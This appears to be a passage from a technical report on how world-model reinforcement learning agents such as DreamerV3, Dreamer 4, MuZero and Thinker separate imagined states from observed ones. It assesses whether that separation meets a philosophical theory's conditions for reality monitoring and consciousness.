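In earlier agents, the right strength for this pull towards predictability was hard to set because it depended on the environment. Detailed 3D scenes contain a lot that doesn't matter for the task, so a strong pull helps. In a game with a static background, a few pixels may be crucial, and a strong pull could make the model discard them. Hafner and colleagues found that a small weight together with the "max(1, …)" in the formulas worked for both.

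The "max" is a technique called free bits. Once the divergence at a time step falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), both terms stay at 1 whatever the networks do, and training stops pushing the two distributions together there. As an invented example, suppose the only uncertainty is whether the cup has come out from behind the box. The prediction gives this a probability of 50%, and the image raises it to 99%. The divergence is then

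0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

which is below the threshold, so the loss does not penalise the gap. If the prediction had given the cup's appearance only 10%, the divergence would be about 2.2 nats, and training would push the two distributions closer. The threshold applies to the whole of z_t, so many small disagreements can add up to more than 1 nat.

Free bits therefore allow a modest difference between observed and imagined states even in a well-trained agent, though whether the agent could use this difference as a monitor is a separate question. Hafner and colleagues use free bits for a different reason, which is that training might otherwise settle on states that are trivial to predict because they contain no information about the image. They also mix 1% of a uniform distribution into the outputs of both networks, so neither perception nor prediction can become completely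 certain. With 32 classes, each class keeps a probability of at least 0.03%.

The loss also compares the two distributions only one step ahead. Both use the same h_t, which f computed from observed states. In the tenth step of a rollout, h_t comes from nine imagined steps, and the loss has no term that compares the result with an image. PlaNet's designers worried about this because a limited-capacity model that is best at predicting one step ahead is not generally best at predicting several. They tried an additional loss, latent overshooting, which trained predictions made several steps ahead to match the corresponding observed states. It helped several other models, but their final agent did not use it.

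### Acting on observed states, learning from imagined ones

When DreamerV3 acts, it repeats the same few operations at every time step:

1. The network f updates the memory h_t from the previous state and action.
2. The encoder reads the new image, and the program draws an observed z_t.
3. The actor reads h_t and z_t and gives a distribution over actions, and the program draws one.
4. The robot carries out the action, and the program stores the image, action, reward and continuation flag in a large memory called the replay buffer.

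Hafner and colleagues state that the agent selects actions without lookahead, so it chooses the arm's movements from observed states alone, without using the dynamics predictor. Prediction still affects those states through the memory and through the way training shaped the encoder.

The training loop starts from the replay buffer. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, gives more details. The program takes 16 stored sequences of 64 steps each and runs the encoder on their images, exactly as it does on live ones. The results are observed states, though they reflect past moments, perhaps from an attempt at the belt several hours ago. The program uses these states to reduce the world-model loss.

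The program then starts rollouts from the observed states, following the general procedure. At every imagined step, the heads also output a reward and a continuation flag. Each rollout runs for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The preprint gives the horizon as 15 in its list of settings and 16 in its main text, which would agree if 16 includes the starting state. If the program starts a rollout from every state in the batch, each training step produces 1,024 rollouts and about 15,000 imagined states.

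Fifteen steps are not many. At 20 steps a second, a rollout would end before the cup had crossed half of the space behind the box. The critic makes up for this by estimating the reward still to come after the end of the rollout. The program combines predicted rewards and critic estimates into a target called the λ-return:

R_t = r_t + γ c_t ((1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1}), with R_T = v_T at the end of the rollout

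Here v_t is the critic's estimate, γ is 0.997, and λ is 0.95. This value of λ gives most of the weight to what happens further along the rollout. The critic learns to predict these returns. Training makes the actor more likely to choose an action if its return was higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was lower. The actor also gets a small bonus for varying its choices.

The table lists the quantities in each part of the process. It splits the training loop in two because the program handles recorded experience differently from rollouts.

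| Quantity | Acting | Training on replayed experience | Training in imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image x_t | Live | Stored | None |
| Memory h_t | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Observed z_t | Yes | Yes | Only at the start |
| Predicted distribution p | Not needed | Yes, for comparison with q | Yes |
| Imagined z_t | No | Not needed | Yes |
| Action | From the actor | Stored | From the actor |
| Reward and continuation | From the environment | Stored | Predicted |
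| Critic's estimate | Not needed | Yes | Yes |

The critic appears in the middle column because it also learns from replayed experience. Hafner and colleagues say that the actor and critic learn "purely" from imagined sequences, but they also add a second critic loss with a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the imagined one. To compute this loss, the program combines the real rewards in a stored sequence with the returns it has just computed from rollouts that started at those same moments. The second loss is meant to improve the critic's estimates where rewards are hard to predict. The critic therefore learns from observed and imagined states in the same training step. Only the weight of the loss distinguishes the two, and the network does not receive that weight as an input.

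Apart from the starting points, the actor learns from imagined states, but when the robot moves it receives only observed ones. This works only because the two kinds of state have the same format and training has made them similar. If the dynamics predictor encoded a cup beside the box differently from the way observed states do, the actor would learn to respond to a pattern that never occurs when the camera is on.

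The networks that read the state (the function f, the three heads, the actor and the critic) all take a pair (h_t, z_t), and none has an input that indicates whether z_t was observed or imagined. Only the schedule distinguishes observed states from imagined ones, and whether this counts as monitoring is a separate question.

DreamerV3 can act and imagine at the same time. Hafner and colleagues train the networks while the agent interacts with its environment, so a computer may be generating imagined rollouts while the arm reaches for a real cup. The rollouts can affect the arm later by changing the actor's parameters, but their states never enter the arm's control loop.

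### From PlaNet to DreamerV3

The recurrent state-space model has kept its basic structure since 2018, but the form of z_t and the way the agents use imagined states have changed.

| Agent | Form of z_t | Use of imagined states | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet (2018) | 30 continuous numbers | Searches through imagined futures before each decision | Six simulated control tasks |
| Dreamer (2019) | Continuous numbers | Trains an actor and a critic | Continuous control |
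| DreamerV2 (2020) | Categorical variables | Trains an actor and a critic | Atari games, above human performance |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Categorical variables | Trains an actor and a critic | More than 150 tasks with the same settings |

PlaNet had no actor, so before each decision it tried out 1,000 candidate action sequences of 12 steps, fitted a new distribution to the best 100, and repeated the process ten times. The original Dreamer moved this work into training, where it used imagined rollouts to train an actor. According to *Dream to Control* (2019), these rollouts start at the "true model states" of past experience, which the agent computed from real observations. Because the whole rollout consists of neural networks, the program could calculate how a small change in an action would have changed later predicted rewards, and adjust the actor accordingly. DreamerV3 instead adjusts its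 actor using only how well each imagined action turned out.

DreamerV2 switched to categorical variables and added KL balancing, which pulls predictions toward perception and perception toward predictions with different strengths. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) tested both changes by removing them, and performance fell substantially on many of the games. The comparison used only two training runs per condition and a slightly earlier version of the agent. DreamerV3 added techniques that let one set of settings work across very different tasks, and in its ablation, the treatment of the KL terms contributed the most. *MuDreamer* (2024) highlights another of these techniques, which compresses large rewards and values so that their scale matters less.

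### Dreamer 4 and the noise level of a frame

The recurrent state-space model is fast but hard to scale to large, varied video datasets. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), therefore replaces it with two separately trained networks with about 2 billion parameters in total.

The tokenizer compresses each video frame. For the video game Minecraft, it turns a frame into 256 tokens of 32 numbers each. It learns by reconstructing frames that are missing up to 90% of their patches. Its parameters stay fixed after training.

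The second network, the dynamics model, is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models). Its input is a sequence in which actions alternate with the tokens of each frame. It uses up to 192 earlier frames, or 9.6 seconds of play, as context instead of keeping a single memory vector like h_t.

It generates a frame by removing noise. During training, the program takes the tokens z_t of a recorded frame and mixes them with random noise ε_t:

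z̃_t = (1 − τ_t) ε_t + τ_t z_t

The signal level τ_t ranges from 0, where the frame is pure noise, to 1, where it is clean. The dynamics model learns to recover the clean tokens from the mixture, the other frames and the actions. To imagine a new frame, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network four times, each time moving closer to a clean frame. Ordinary diffusion models, which also generate images by removing noise, need 64 or more steps. Dreamer 4 needs only four because it also learns to cover two small steps in one large one.

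In Dreamer 4, the tokenizer produces the tokens for an observed frame, and the dynamics model produces the tokens for an imagined one. Both kinds of token occupy the same positions in the sequence, and the transformer processes them in the same way. PlaNet also treated observed and imagined states alike. However, the two networks are no longer trained to match each other. The tokenizer's parameters are fixed while the dynamics model learns, so only the predictions change to match the tokenizer's output. There is no KL term or free-bits threshold.

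Unlike its predecessors, Dreamer 4 gives its transformer an extra token with each frame, which encodes the frame's signal level and the size of the denoising step. Training sets the signal level separately for each frame, so a nearly clean frame may be followed by one that is mostly noise. Because the transformer receives these levels, it can learn to rely more on the cleaner frame.

The signal level records how much noise the program has mixed into a frame, not where the frame came from. In training, even a frame with a level close to zero started out as a real recording. When the model generates a sequence, the program slightly corrupts the past frames again so that small flaws in the model's output do less harm. Hafner and colleagues describe this for past inputs in general and do not distinguish recorded frames from generated ones. They give the resulting signal level as 0.1, which by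 their definition would be 90% noise. Since they call the corruption slight, they may mean 10% noise.

The actor and critic of earlier versions become small heads on the same transformer. The designers connect them to it with agent tokens, which carry the current task, such as mining iron. Agent tokens can attend to all the other tokens, but no other token can attend to them, so the task can influence the predicted world only through the agent's actions. Without this restriction, the model might learn to predict that a player will find a diamond because the task is to find one.

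After learning to predict video, the network learns to imitate human players and to predict rewards. In the last phase, the program generates rollouts from recorded starting points and updates only the policy and value heads, while the transformer stays fixed. The agent never plays the game during training.

### The offline Minecraft test

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, then had it play 1,000 60-minute episodes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. The aim was to obtain a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which Dreamer 4 and three other agents obtained each item. The first of these, OpenAI's VPT agent, learned by imitation, mostly from 270,000 hours of web video. The second started from Gemma 3,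 a model pretrained on images and text. The third is Dreamer 4 before its training in imagination.

| Item | VPT | Gemma 3 agent | Dreamer 4, imitation only | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The last two columns are the most informative because the two agents share a world model but differ in whether they practised on imagined events. Practice made little difference to the easy items, and success on a few of them fell slightly. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29% and cut the average time to get one from 17 minutes to about 13. The diamond result amounts to seven successful episodes, enough to show that the agent can get one but too few for a precise rate.

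DreamerV3 had already found diamonds, doing so in 0.4% of episodes by the end of its training. That figure is not comparable because DreamerV3 learned by playing, received its inventory as a list, and could craft items with a single command.

The Dreamer 4 heads trained on imagined frames evidently work on real ones. Hafner and colleagues tested the accuracy of the imagined frames separately, by having a person play inside the world model. The player started from a real frame and attempted tasks such as building a wall or riding a boat, while the model generated every later frame. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's world model and 5 of 16 in the best competing one, which tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model does not retain anything that has been out of view for longer than its 9.6 seconds of context, and inventory items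 sometimes change for no reason.

### Later work on the same design

No official successor to Dreamer 4 seems to have appeared by October 2026, and other groups also still build on the older DreamerV3. The four agents in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* are DreamerV3 itself, a variant that learns without reconstructing images, and two agents that replace the recurrent network with transformers. All four use categorical latent states and rollouts of 15 or 16 steps.

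*DreamTest* (2026) adapts the recurrent state-space model to look for situations where a trained agent fails. Its rollouts start from a description of the environment's setup, such as where the obstacles are, so even the first state does not come from an observation.

With transformers, the only difference between observing and imagining can be which frames the program puts in the model's context. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) defines "dreaming" this way in experiments where a world model predicts what a room looks like when an observer returns to it. Normally the program stores the true frame in the history after each prediction. In the dreaming condition, it stores the true frame on the first visit to a room and the model's own prediction on later visits, so the model then predicts from a history containing both.

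## Whether Dreamer's separation of the two counts as reality monitoring

Dijkstra and colleagues compared three ways of imagining in 2026, which were reusing the perceptual system, using a duplicate system, and using a separate simulator that works on copies. Only the first makes it possible to confuse imagination with perception, because in the other two the location of imagined activity would show its source. Whether Dreamer faces this problem therefore depends on which arrangement it has.

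### One model, run in two modes

Dreamer uses the same components for both kinds of state, except for the encoder and the dynamics predictor, which each handle one. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) likewise describes the recurrent state-space model as a single model with "two distinct modes". Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models*, call these modes interaction and imagination. Dreamer has a separate network for each mode, whereas some world models, such as Ha and Schmidhuber's, imagine by running the interaction mode on their own reconstructions in place of real observations.

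Computers complicate the comparison with brains, however, because a program can run one network twice at the same moment and keep the results in different parts of its memory, whereas two uses of the same neurons compete for those cells. When DreamerV3 imagines while the arm is moving, its representations of the imagined cup and the real one share a format and learned parameters, but no activity. In this respect Dreamer looks more like the duplicate system. Dijkstra and colleagues consider a duplicate a very inefficient use of neural resources, but a computer can easily copy a trained network.

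So it matters what "one medium" means. Michel argues for a monitor because similar signals should sometimes affect belief differently, and that argument concerns what later stages of processing receive. Dreamer's actor and critic receive the same kind of vector in either mode, so by that standard the medium is shared. The contents of an observed state while the cup is hidden are a better reason to conclude that it is shared.

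Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) consider two shortcuts that a brain that reuses its perceptual system for imagination could use to tell imagination from perception. Imagination might involve only part of the system, such as the part that represents shape and movement but not colour, and the brain could check whether the rest was active. Alternatively, imagination might have its own signature, such as top-down control. They find neither reliable in people. Someone wondering whether tea-flavoured jelly would taste good has to simulate fine sensory detail. Unwanted images come to mind without top-down control, and people use top-down control in perception whenever they pay attention. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain needs a flexible process that weighs several cues.

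They do not discuss a schedule like Dreamer's, which sets in advance when the system perceives, when it imagines and what happens to the results. People could hardly depend on such a schedule, since they imagine with their eyes open.

### The case that the schedule is a monitor

For rollouts, the schedule perfectly performs what Michel considers the monitor's main function, which is to keep internal signals from having the effects of external ones. For example, Dijkstra and colleagues say that imagining a tiger should not make a person run away, and imagining tea-jelly should not make them decide they have had their share of sweets. DreamerV3 avoids both mistakes. An imagined danger can make the actor more cautious in future, but it does not move the arm now. An imagined reward affects learning, but the program never adds it to the replay buffer's record of rewards received.

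If a person never hallucinated and never mistook a faint real image for an imagined one, psychologists would say that their reality monitoring was excellent. A functionalist has some reason to apply the same standard to Dreamer, because functionalists classify a mechanism by what it does, whether or not it resembles a region of prefrontal cortex.

A defender of the schedule could also argue that the program does record the source of each state, by where it stores it. The program keeps the live state and the rollouts in different variables and treats them differently, so on this view the variable serves as the tag. Similarly, someone who files invoices in one drawer and estimates in another doesn't need to write "estimate" on every sheet.

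### What the schedule leaves out

Dreamer's schedule separates perception from imagination reliably only if the encoder receives live camera images. Suppose a fault in the cup robot sends decoded frames from a rollout to the encoder instead. Because the program has used the encoder, it treats the resulting state as observed, and the arm reaches for a cup that exists only in the rollout. A camera that froze while the cup was in view would have a similar effect. The schedule cannot detect either fault, because it depends only on which network the program calls and not on what the state contains. Michel's monitor takes the signal itself as input. It can be fooled too, but it could in principle detect that the cup's image stays still when the camera moves.

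The actor does not make up for this. It receives a state without any record of whether that state was perceived or imagined, and would act on an imagined one if the program supplied it. Karamzade and colleagues designed agents to do this. They studied tasks in which each observation arrives a fixed number of steps late, as it might over a congested network. One of their adaptations of DreamerV3 starts from the latest state it can compute from an observation, uses the world model to predict the present state from the actions taken since, and gives this prediction to the policy. With this method, the cup robot would choose every movement from an imagined state if its images arrived four steps late. One of the methods they tested outperformed a naive use of the world model by up to 250%.

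Acting on an imagined state is therefore not always a mistake. It depends on how reliable the state is, and a record of its source does not settle that. Karamzade and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small invented problem. An agent earns a reward for one action in a first state, needs a different action to get back from a second, and can end up stuck for good in a third. A number δ between 0 and ½ sets how random the moves are. If the agent learns its state one step late, the best it can achieve, as a fraction of what it could achieve without the delay, is

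(1 − γ) / ((1 − γδ)(1 − γ(1 − δ)))

With δ = 0 the agent can work out where it is, and the fraction is 1. With δ = ½ and DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the fraction is about 0.012, so the agent loses almost 99% of the value because of the delay. In both cases the agent has to act without observing its current state. A schedule would treat the two cases alike, although the agent's prediction is certain in the first and close to chance in the second.

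Dreamer's training also tends to remove the evidence that a monitor would need, because it makes imagined states resemble observed ones. Karamzade and colleagues call the ideal result congruence. A world model is congruent with its environment if, for any sequence of actions, its imagined latent states and rewards have the same joint distribution as those it would get from real observations. If an agent achieved this, no mechanism given only the states, actions and rewards could tell better than chance which mode had produced them. Real agents fall short of congruence, so some differences remain, but the schedule does not use them.

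Dreaming shows that an animal can stop imagination from driving its behaviour without recognising it as imagination. In the stage of sleep with the most vivid dreams, the brain blocks most voluntary movement, so a sleeper who dreams of running from a tiger stays in bed. In their 2022 paper, Dijkstra and colleagues class ordinary dreaming as a source confusion, because the sleeper is generally unaware that the experience is not real. If preventing imagined states from moving the muscles were enough for reality monitoring, they would have to class dreaming as a success.

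### Managing without a monitor

Perhaps Dreamer has no monitor because it doesn't need one. Dijkstra and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an agent needs to keep track of what is imagined and what is real as soon as it can simulate events offline. DreamerV3 spends most of its training simulating events offline, but a fixed order of operations is enough to keep track. Dijkstra and colleagues also explain why this is harder for people. Eye movements shift the image of a real object across the retina, but the brain also remaps internally generated representations when the eyes move. The shift may therefore fail as a cue unless the monitor has direct access to the retina, which on Michel's account it lacks. Dreamer's program has something close to that access because it controls whether an image enters the computation of a state, so it doesn't need to infer from the state whether it was imagined.

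Dreamer seems to keep imagined rollouts separate from perception because its design leaves no opportunity to confuse them, not because a reality monitor tells them apart. An engineer therefore has no reason to regard the missing monitor as a fault, at least for rollouts.

For Michel, though, a state without a pointer is still unconscious, and he makes no exception for systems that manage without a monitor. This has the odd consequence that, of two robots that fetch cups equally well, only one might be conscious, and only because its designers gave it a harder problem to solve. A defender of the theory can accept this, since the theory and the functionalism behind it concern how a system works, not how well it performs.

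It might also seem odd to call something a monitor if it never makes mistakes. Much of Michel's evidence consists of errors, and he predicts that experimenters can trick the monitor. He cites a study by Rahnev and colleagues in which adding noise directly to the visual cortex made people less accurate on a visual task but more confident. The schedule can't go wrong in this way for rollouts.

But these errors are evidence that people have a monitor with imperfect cues, and Michel's formulation doesn't exclude a monitor with perfect ones. The theory does require the verdict to depend on the signal. Suppose a sign painted with "20°C" hangs in a room that the heating keeps at 20°C. The sign is always right, and so is a perfect thermometer, but only the thermometer's reading would change if the heating failed. The schedule is like the sign, because the program goes on treating the state as observed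 even when the camera is frozen or a rollout is fed to the encoder. The objection to counting the schedule as a monitor is therefore that it doesn't respond to the signal it is supposed to assess, whether or not it ever errs.

### What the robot sees while the cup is hidden

The schedule classifies each state as a whole as either observed or imagined, which is too coarse when part of the scene is out of view. While the cup is behind the box, every state still counts as observed, even if the image contributes little to the agent's estimate of where the cup is.

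Suppose that before the new image arrives, the agent's prediction gives a 90% chance that the cup is still moving along behind the box and a 10% chance that someone has reached in and taken it. The front of the box looks the same either way. If k is the probability of the image under each possibility, Bayes' rule gives

0.9k / (0.9k + 0.1k) = 0.9

The image adds no information about the cup, so an ideal encoder would produce the same probabilities for it as the dynamics predictor. But the image does determine the position of the box. A single observed state can therefore contain both a perceived box and a predicted cup.

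This undermines the bungalow defence. Here, a single vector in the loop that controls the arm carries both perception and internal generation. The program computes both in one pass through the encoder, so the schedule cannot separate them. This also removes the doubt about whether Dreamer has a shared medium, since the two no longer occupy separate parts of the computer's memory.

Michel states the theory for represented features, so a single label for the whole state is not enough. In motion-induced blindness, for example, a bright yellow disc disappears from a person's view while the rotating grid of blue crosses around it stays visible. Michel suggests that the monitor may discard the disc because it stays still while the background moves, as a blind spot from retinal damage would. If he is right, the monitor can reject one part of a scene while accepting the rest. Similarly, a monitor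 in the robot would need to classify the box as seen and the cup as remembered or expected.

A monitor would have trouble making this split in DreamerV3. Training does not assign the cup to any particular variable. Information about its position may be spread across the memory and many of the variables in z_t, mixed with information about the belt. Michel's pointer refers to an address, and there may be no address that holds only information about the cup.

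Dreamer 4 divides each frame into many tokens but assigns one signal level to the whole frame. The agent tokens can attend to that level, so Dreamer 4's policy, unlike DreamerV3's actor, can receive information about how noisy a frame is. However, the level does not measure accuracy, and a badly imagined frame gets the same level as a well imagined one. The level also wouldn't help much with the hidden cup. Dreamer 4's evidence about the cup is probably in the tokens of earlier frames, and even a noise-free frame from two seconds ago can't show what someone has done behind the box since.

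Even a separate label for each feature might not be enough, because dependence on current input comes in degrees. Change the example so that the 10% risk is that the belt has stopped. Now the visible stretches of belt are informative. If an image of a moving belt is 20 times as likely when the belt is running, the probability that the cup is still moving rises to

(0.9 × 20) / (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.994

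The camera still has no view of the cup, but the estimate of the cup's position now depends partly on the current image. Michel's sample verdicts, "reflects the world as it is right now" and "is internally generated", both seem to apply. The theory does not specify how much current evidence is needed for the cup to count as perceived, so a designer would have to decide.

DreamerV3 also discards information about reliability before it reaches the actor. The encoder computes probabilities, but the actor receives one sample drawn from them. If a cup has a 90% chance of being there, most samples will show it as present and some as absent, and neither kind will include the probability. The actor may still learn to be careful, since the memory can encode how long the cup has been out of view and training may reward waiting. This caution would be a habit for dealing with hidden cups, and an actor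 can acquire it without any part of the system assessing the actor's current state.

### Whether an actor and a critic hold beliefs

The remaining condition is that a monitor's output must go to a general system for belief and action that is strongly disposed to follow it. Dreamer has part of such a system, because its actor and critic select and evaluate actions in pursuit of reward. The latent state they take as input also serves more than one purpose, since other networks use it to predict rewards and reconstruct images.

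The actor has no way to reject a state. This differs from the stubborn disposition to believe that the theory describes, which requires that a system can also hold a conflicting belief. Dijkstra and colleagues discuss several cases of such conflict in their 2022 paper. People in lucid dreams know that they are dreaming while the dream continues, and a drug-induced hallucination can feel real to someone who knows that the drug is causing it. Dreamer has no separate place to store a contrary belief. Whatever the agent has learned about the cup reaches the actor through the latent state, which the actor turns into a movement.

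Generality is a further problem. If a technician puts a note reading "belt broken" in front of the camera, a person who reads it can stop waiting for the cup, walk round the box to fetch it, or ring the maintenance department. DreamerV3's actor could learn to respond to the note if its past attempts had included similar ones. The world model might also learn from recordings that the note predicts a stationary belt, and training in imagination could then adjust the actor. However, this would take many updates and would produce a new habit in the cup task rather than a fact that the agent could use for something else the same afternoon.

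One could instead look for beliefs in the world model. It can predict the consequences of any sequence of actions, including ones the agent has never tried, which is closer to general knowledge than anything in the actor. But DreamerV3 does not use these predictions when it acts, so any reasoning about consequences happened during training, and only its effects on the actor's parameters remain.

DreamerV3's success on many tasks with one configuration shows that its learning algorithm is general, but an agent that learns to fetch cups does not thereby know how to play Atari games. Hafner and colleagues list learning a single world model across domains as a direction for future research. Dreamer 4 goes somewhat further, because one network handles several Minecraft tasks. However, its policy still produces only mouse and keyboard actions, and Hafner and colleagues do not describe any process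 that draws conclusions by combining beliefs.

The theory leaves open how general a belief system has to be, so a generous reader might count Dreamer's actor and critic as closer to one. That would make little difference, because the condition requires the system to follow a monitor's output, and Dreamer has no such output.

### Dreamer's score on the four conditions

The scores below are this report's application of the published conditions to DreamerV3, with relevant differences in Dreamer 4 noted, and are not findings by the theory's proponents. Someone who accepts the argument about drawers could change the second score to "partly met", since the program treats rollouts according to their source. That reader would still have to explain what assesses a state's reliability and what distinguishes the hidden cup from the visible box.

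| Condition | Score | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception and internal generation share one medium | Met | Observed and imagined states have the same format, and the same actor and critic read both. While the cup is hidden, one observed state combines current input with prediction. |
| 2. A mechanism assesses the source and reliability of states in it | Not met | The schedule fixes how the program computes each state and never examines the result. When the agent acts, nothing checks whether the state is likely to be accurate. |
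| 3. The mechanism's output is about those states | Not met | DreamerV3 attaches no tag to a state or to any feature in it. Dreamer 4 attaches a noise level to each frame, but the program sets the level without assessing the frame. |
| 4. A general belief and action system is strongly disposed to follow that output | Not met, though one part is present | The actor and critic select and evaluate actions in pursuit of reward. They do not combine beliefs or reason from them, and they receive no verdict that they could follow. |

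## Agents that imagine while they are acting

Unlike Dreamer, which schedules its rollouts outside the loop that controls the arm, some agents imagine inside that loop. Between one camera image and the next, they try out several reaches in the world model and use the results to help choose which one to carry out. An imagined cup and a real one can then affect the same decision, so something has to stop the agent from treating the imagined cup as present.

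### Search trees and planners

MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without receiving their rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

observed state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

imagined state and reward: s^k, r^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k)

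policy and value, for either kind of state: p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

Before each move, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search, which puts the observed state at the root of a tree and adds imagined states below it, using the outputs of f to decide which branches to extend. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains that MuZero uses its learned value function at the end of a branch instead of playing on at random. MuZero runs 800 such simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari, then favours the action that the search tried most often at the root.

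Only a state's place in the search tree shows whether it was observed. The search program uses this information, but f does not receive it. If a fault put an imagined state at the root, MuZero would search from it as usual and choose a move for the imagined board instead of the real one.

Unlike Dreamer, MuZero has no loss that pulls imagined states towards observed ones. Training only requires the rewards, values and policies predicted from an imagined state to match their targets from the real game, up to five steps ahead. The same position could therefore be encoded quite differently when imagined than when observed, and still lead to the same predictions. MuZero has no monitor, but one might be able to use such differences to tell imagined states from observed ones.

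MuZero slightly outperformed its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, although AlphaZero was given the rules. MuZero's median Atari score was 2,041% of the human score, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier agent. Imagining at decision time helped much less in Atari than in Go. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the trained agent played well with only one.

TD-MPC2 does something similar for robot arms and simulated bodies. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, use a planner much like PlaNet's. It scores each candidate action sequence by its predicted rewards plus an estimate of what would follow, and the agent carries out only the first action before planning again. One part of the loss makes each imagined state z′ resemble what the encoder h computes from the observation s′ that actually followed:

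‖z′ − sg(h(s′))‖²

TD-MPC2 learned 104 control tasks with one set of hyperparameters, and did so more efficiently than earlier agents, including DreamerV3. Each task had three training runs. A single version with 317 million parameters performed 80 tasks. Hansen and colleagues call the world model "implicit" because it has no decoder, but in Oh's terms it is explicit because the planner can run it forward. Unlike Dreamer's, its encoder has no running memory, so a cup that stayed behind the box would eventually drop out of the observed state.

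In both agents, imagined states influence the action only through scores. The cup robot's planner might score a reach to the right at 0.7 and a reach to the left at 0.4, so the arm would reach right. This is still a schedule, but it now runs many times within each decision.

The agent in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao et al., 2021) also searches a tree before acting. It is inspired by the idea that conscious attention selects a few relevant things at a time, which is separate from reality monitoring. Its value estimator learns only from real data, because Zhao and colleagues worry that an inaccurate model could train it on "delusional" transitions. The agent therefore protects both its movements and its learning from imagination, whereas Dreamer's critic learns mostly from imagined events. The agent also represents a scene as a set of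 objects, each with a fixed position code. This would give Michel's pointers something to refer to, although the agent attaches no verdict to any object.

### A separate channel into the policy

*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent whose learned policy takes imagined futures as input. For every available action, the agent imagines a rollout of predicted images and rewards, usually five steps long. A recurrent network, the rollout encoder, turns each rollout into a short code. A second path processes only the real observation. Each path's output always enters the policy network through the same connections, so the connections distinguish input from the imagined rollouts from input from the real observation.

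A brain with a duplicate perceptual system could tell imagination from perception in the same way, by where the activity occurs. The separation is incomplete here because the world model receives real and imagined images through the same input, but the two are carried separately by the time they reach the policy.

Weber and colleagues tested the agent on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent solved 85% of levels. A standard agent without a world model solved under 60%, and a larger version of that standard agent solved 70%. A version of the agent whose world model just copied the current image did far worse, so the extra network does not explain the gain.

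Weber and colleagues then gave the agent a much poorer world model, in which boxes and other objects vanished or appeared twice as a rollout went on. The agent still did about as well. A simpler agent, which had no rollout encoder and relied directly on predicted rewards and values, failed badly with the same model. They conclude that the encoder can learn to ignore the later parts of a rollout as errors build up.

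This comes close to assessing reliability, but the encoder may not have checked the images for errors. Late steps were generally worse than early ones throughout its training, so it could have learned to discount late steps by position alone. The evidence is also limited, because the simpler agent's curves come from one training run each, and the full agent eventually did better with the poor model than with the good one, which Weber and colleagues think was probably due to random initialisation.

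### Choosing whether to act or imagine

All the agents so far imagine on a schedule set by their designers. *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the imagination-based planner, an agent that chooses when to imagine. At each step, a network called the manager decides whether to act or imagine, and which state to imagine from. A second network, the controller, proposes an action. Depending on the manager's choice, the program sends the action to the world or to the world model. A recurrent memory stores what happened, including the manager's choice and counts of the real and imagined steps so far.

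The controller receives a state and a summary of the memory from before the manager's current choice. If the manager chooses to imagine from the present state, the controller gets the same input as if the manager had chosen to act, so it has no information about whether its proposed action will be executed or only imagined. That information enters the memory only afterwards and can then affect later decisions.

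This record resembles voluntary control, one of the cues that Michel thinks the brain's monitor uses. In people the cue is imperfect because some images arise involuntarily. This never happens in the planner, because its world model runs only when the manager has chosen to imagine.

In the main experiment, the planner had to steer a spaceship to its mothership past five planets whose gravity bent its path. Allowing it more imagined steps reduced the sum of its fuel use and final distance from the mothership. When Pascanu and colleagues penalized it for imagining, it imagined less and eventually stopped, and it steered worse. In a preliminary maze experiment with a perfect world model, a planner that could go back and imagine a different sequence of steps came about 25% closer to the best possible reward than simpler strategies.

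### One policy for real and imaginary steps

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) has a single agent both imagine and act, and labels each step as imaginary or real. The agent takes 19 imaginary steps before every real one. In an imaginary step, its action goes to the world model instead of the environment, and it can also ask to return to the real starting point. The idea comes from a neuroscience hypothesis that the brain plans by directing ordinary actions at an internal model.

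The agent's input includes the current step number, from 1 to 20, and a flag that shows whether the model has just returned to its starting point. The network has separate outputs for real and imaginary actions, and the program selects between them by step type.

The label matters because the agent chooses its real action while its input describes an imagined scene. In the main experiments, that input contains the world model's hidden state for the current point in the search. This state comes from the real observation on step 1 but is imagined on every later step, including step 20, when the agent chooses its real action. The cup robot would have to move its arm while the most detailed part of its input described, say, a gripper already closed on the cup. Its only information about the present would be its own memory and a summary of the real starting point, such as the estimated value of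 each option. The step number marks the described scene as hypothetical even though the next movement will be real.

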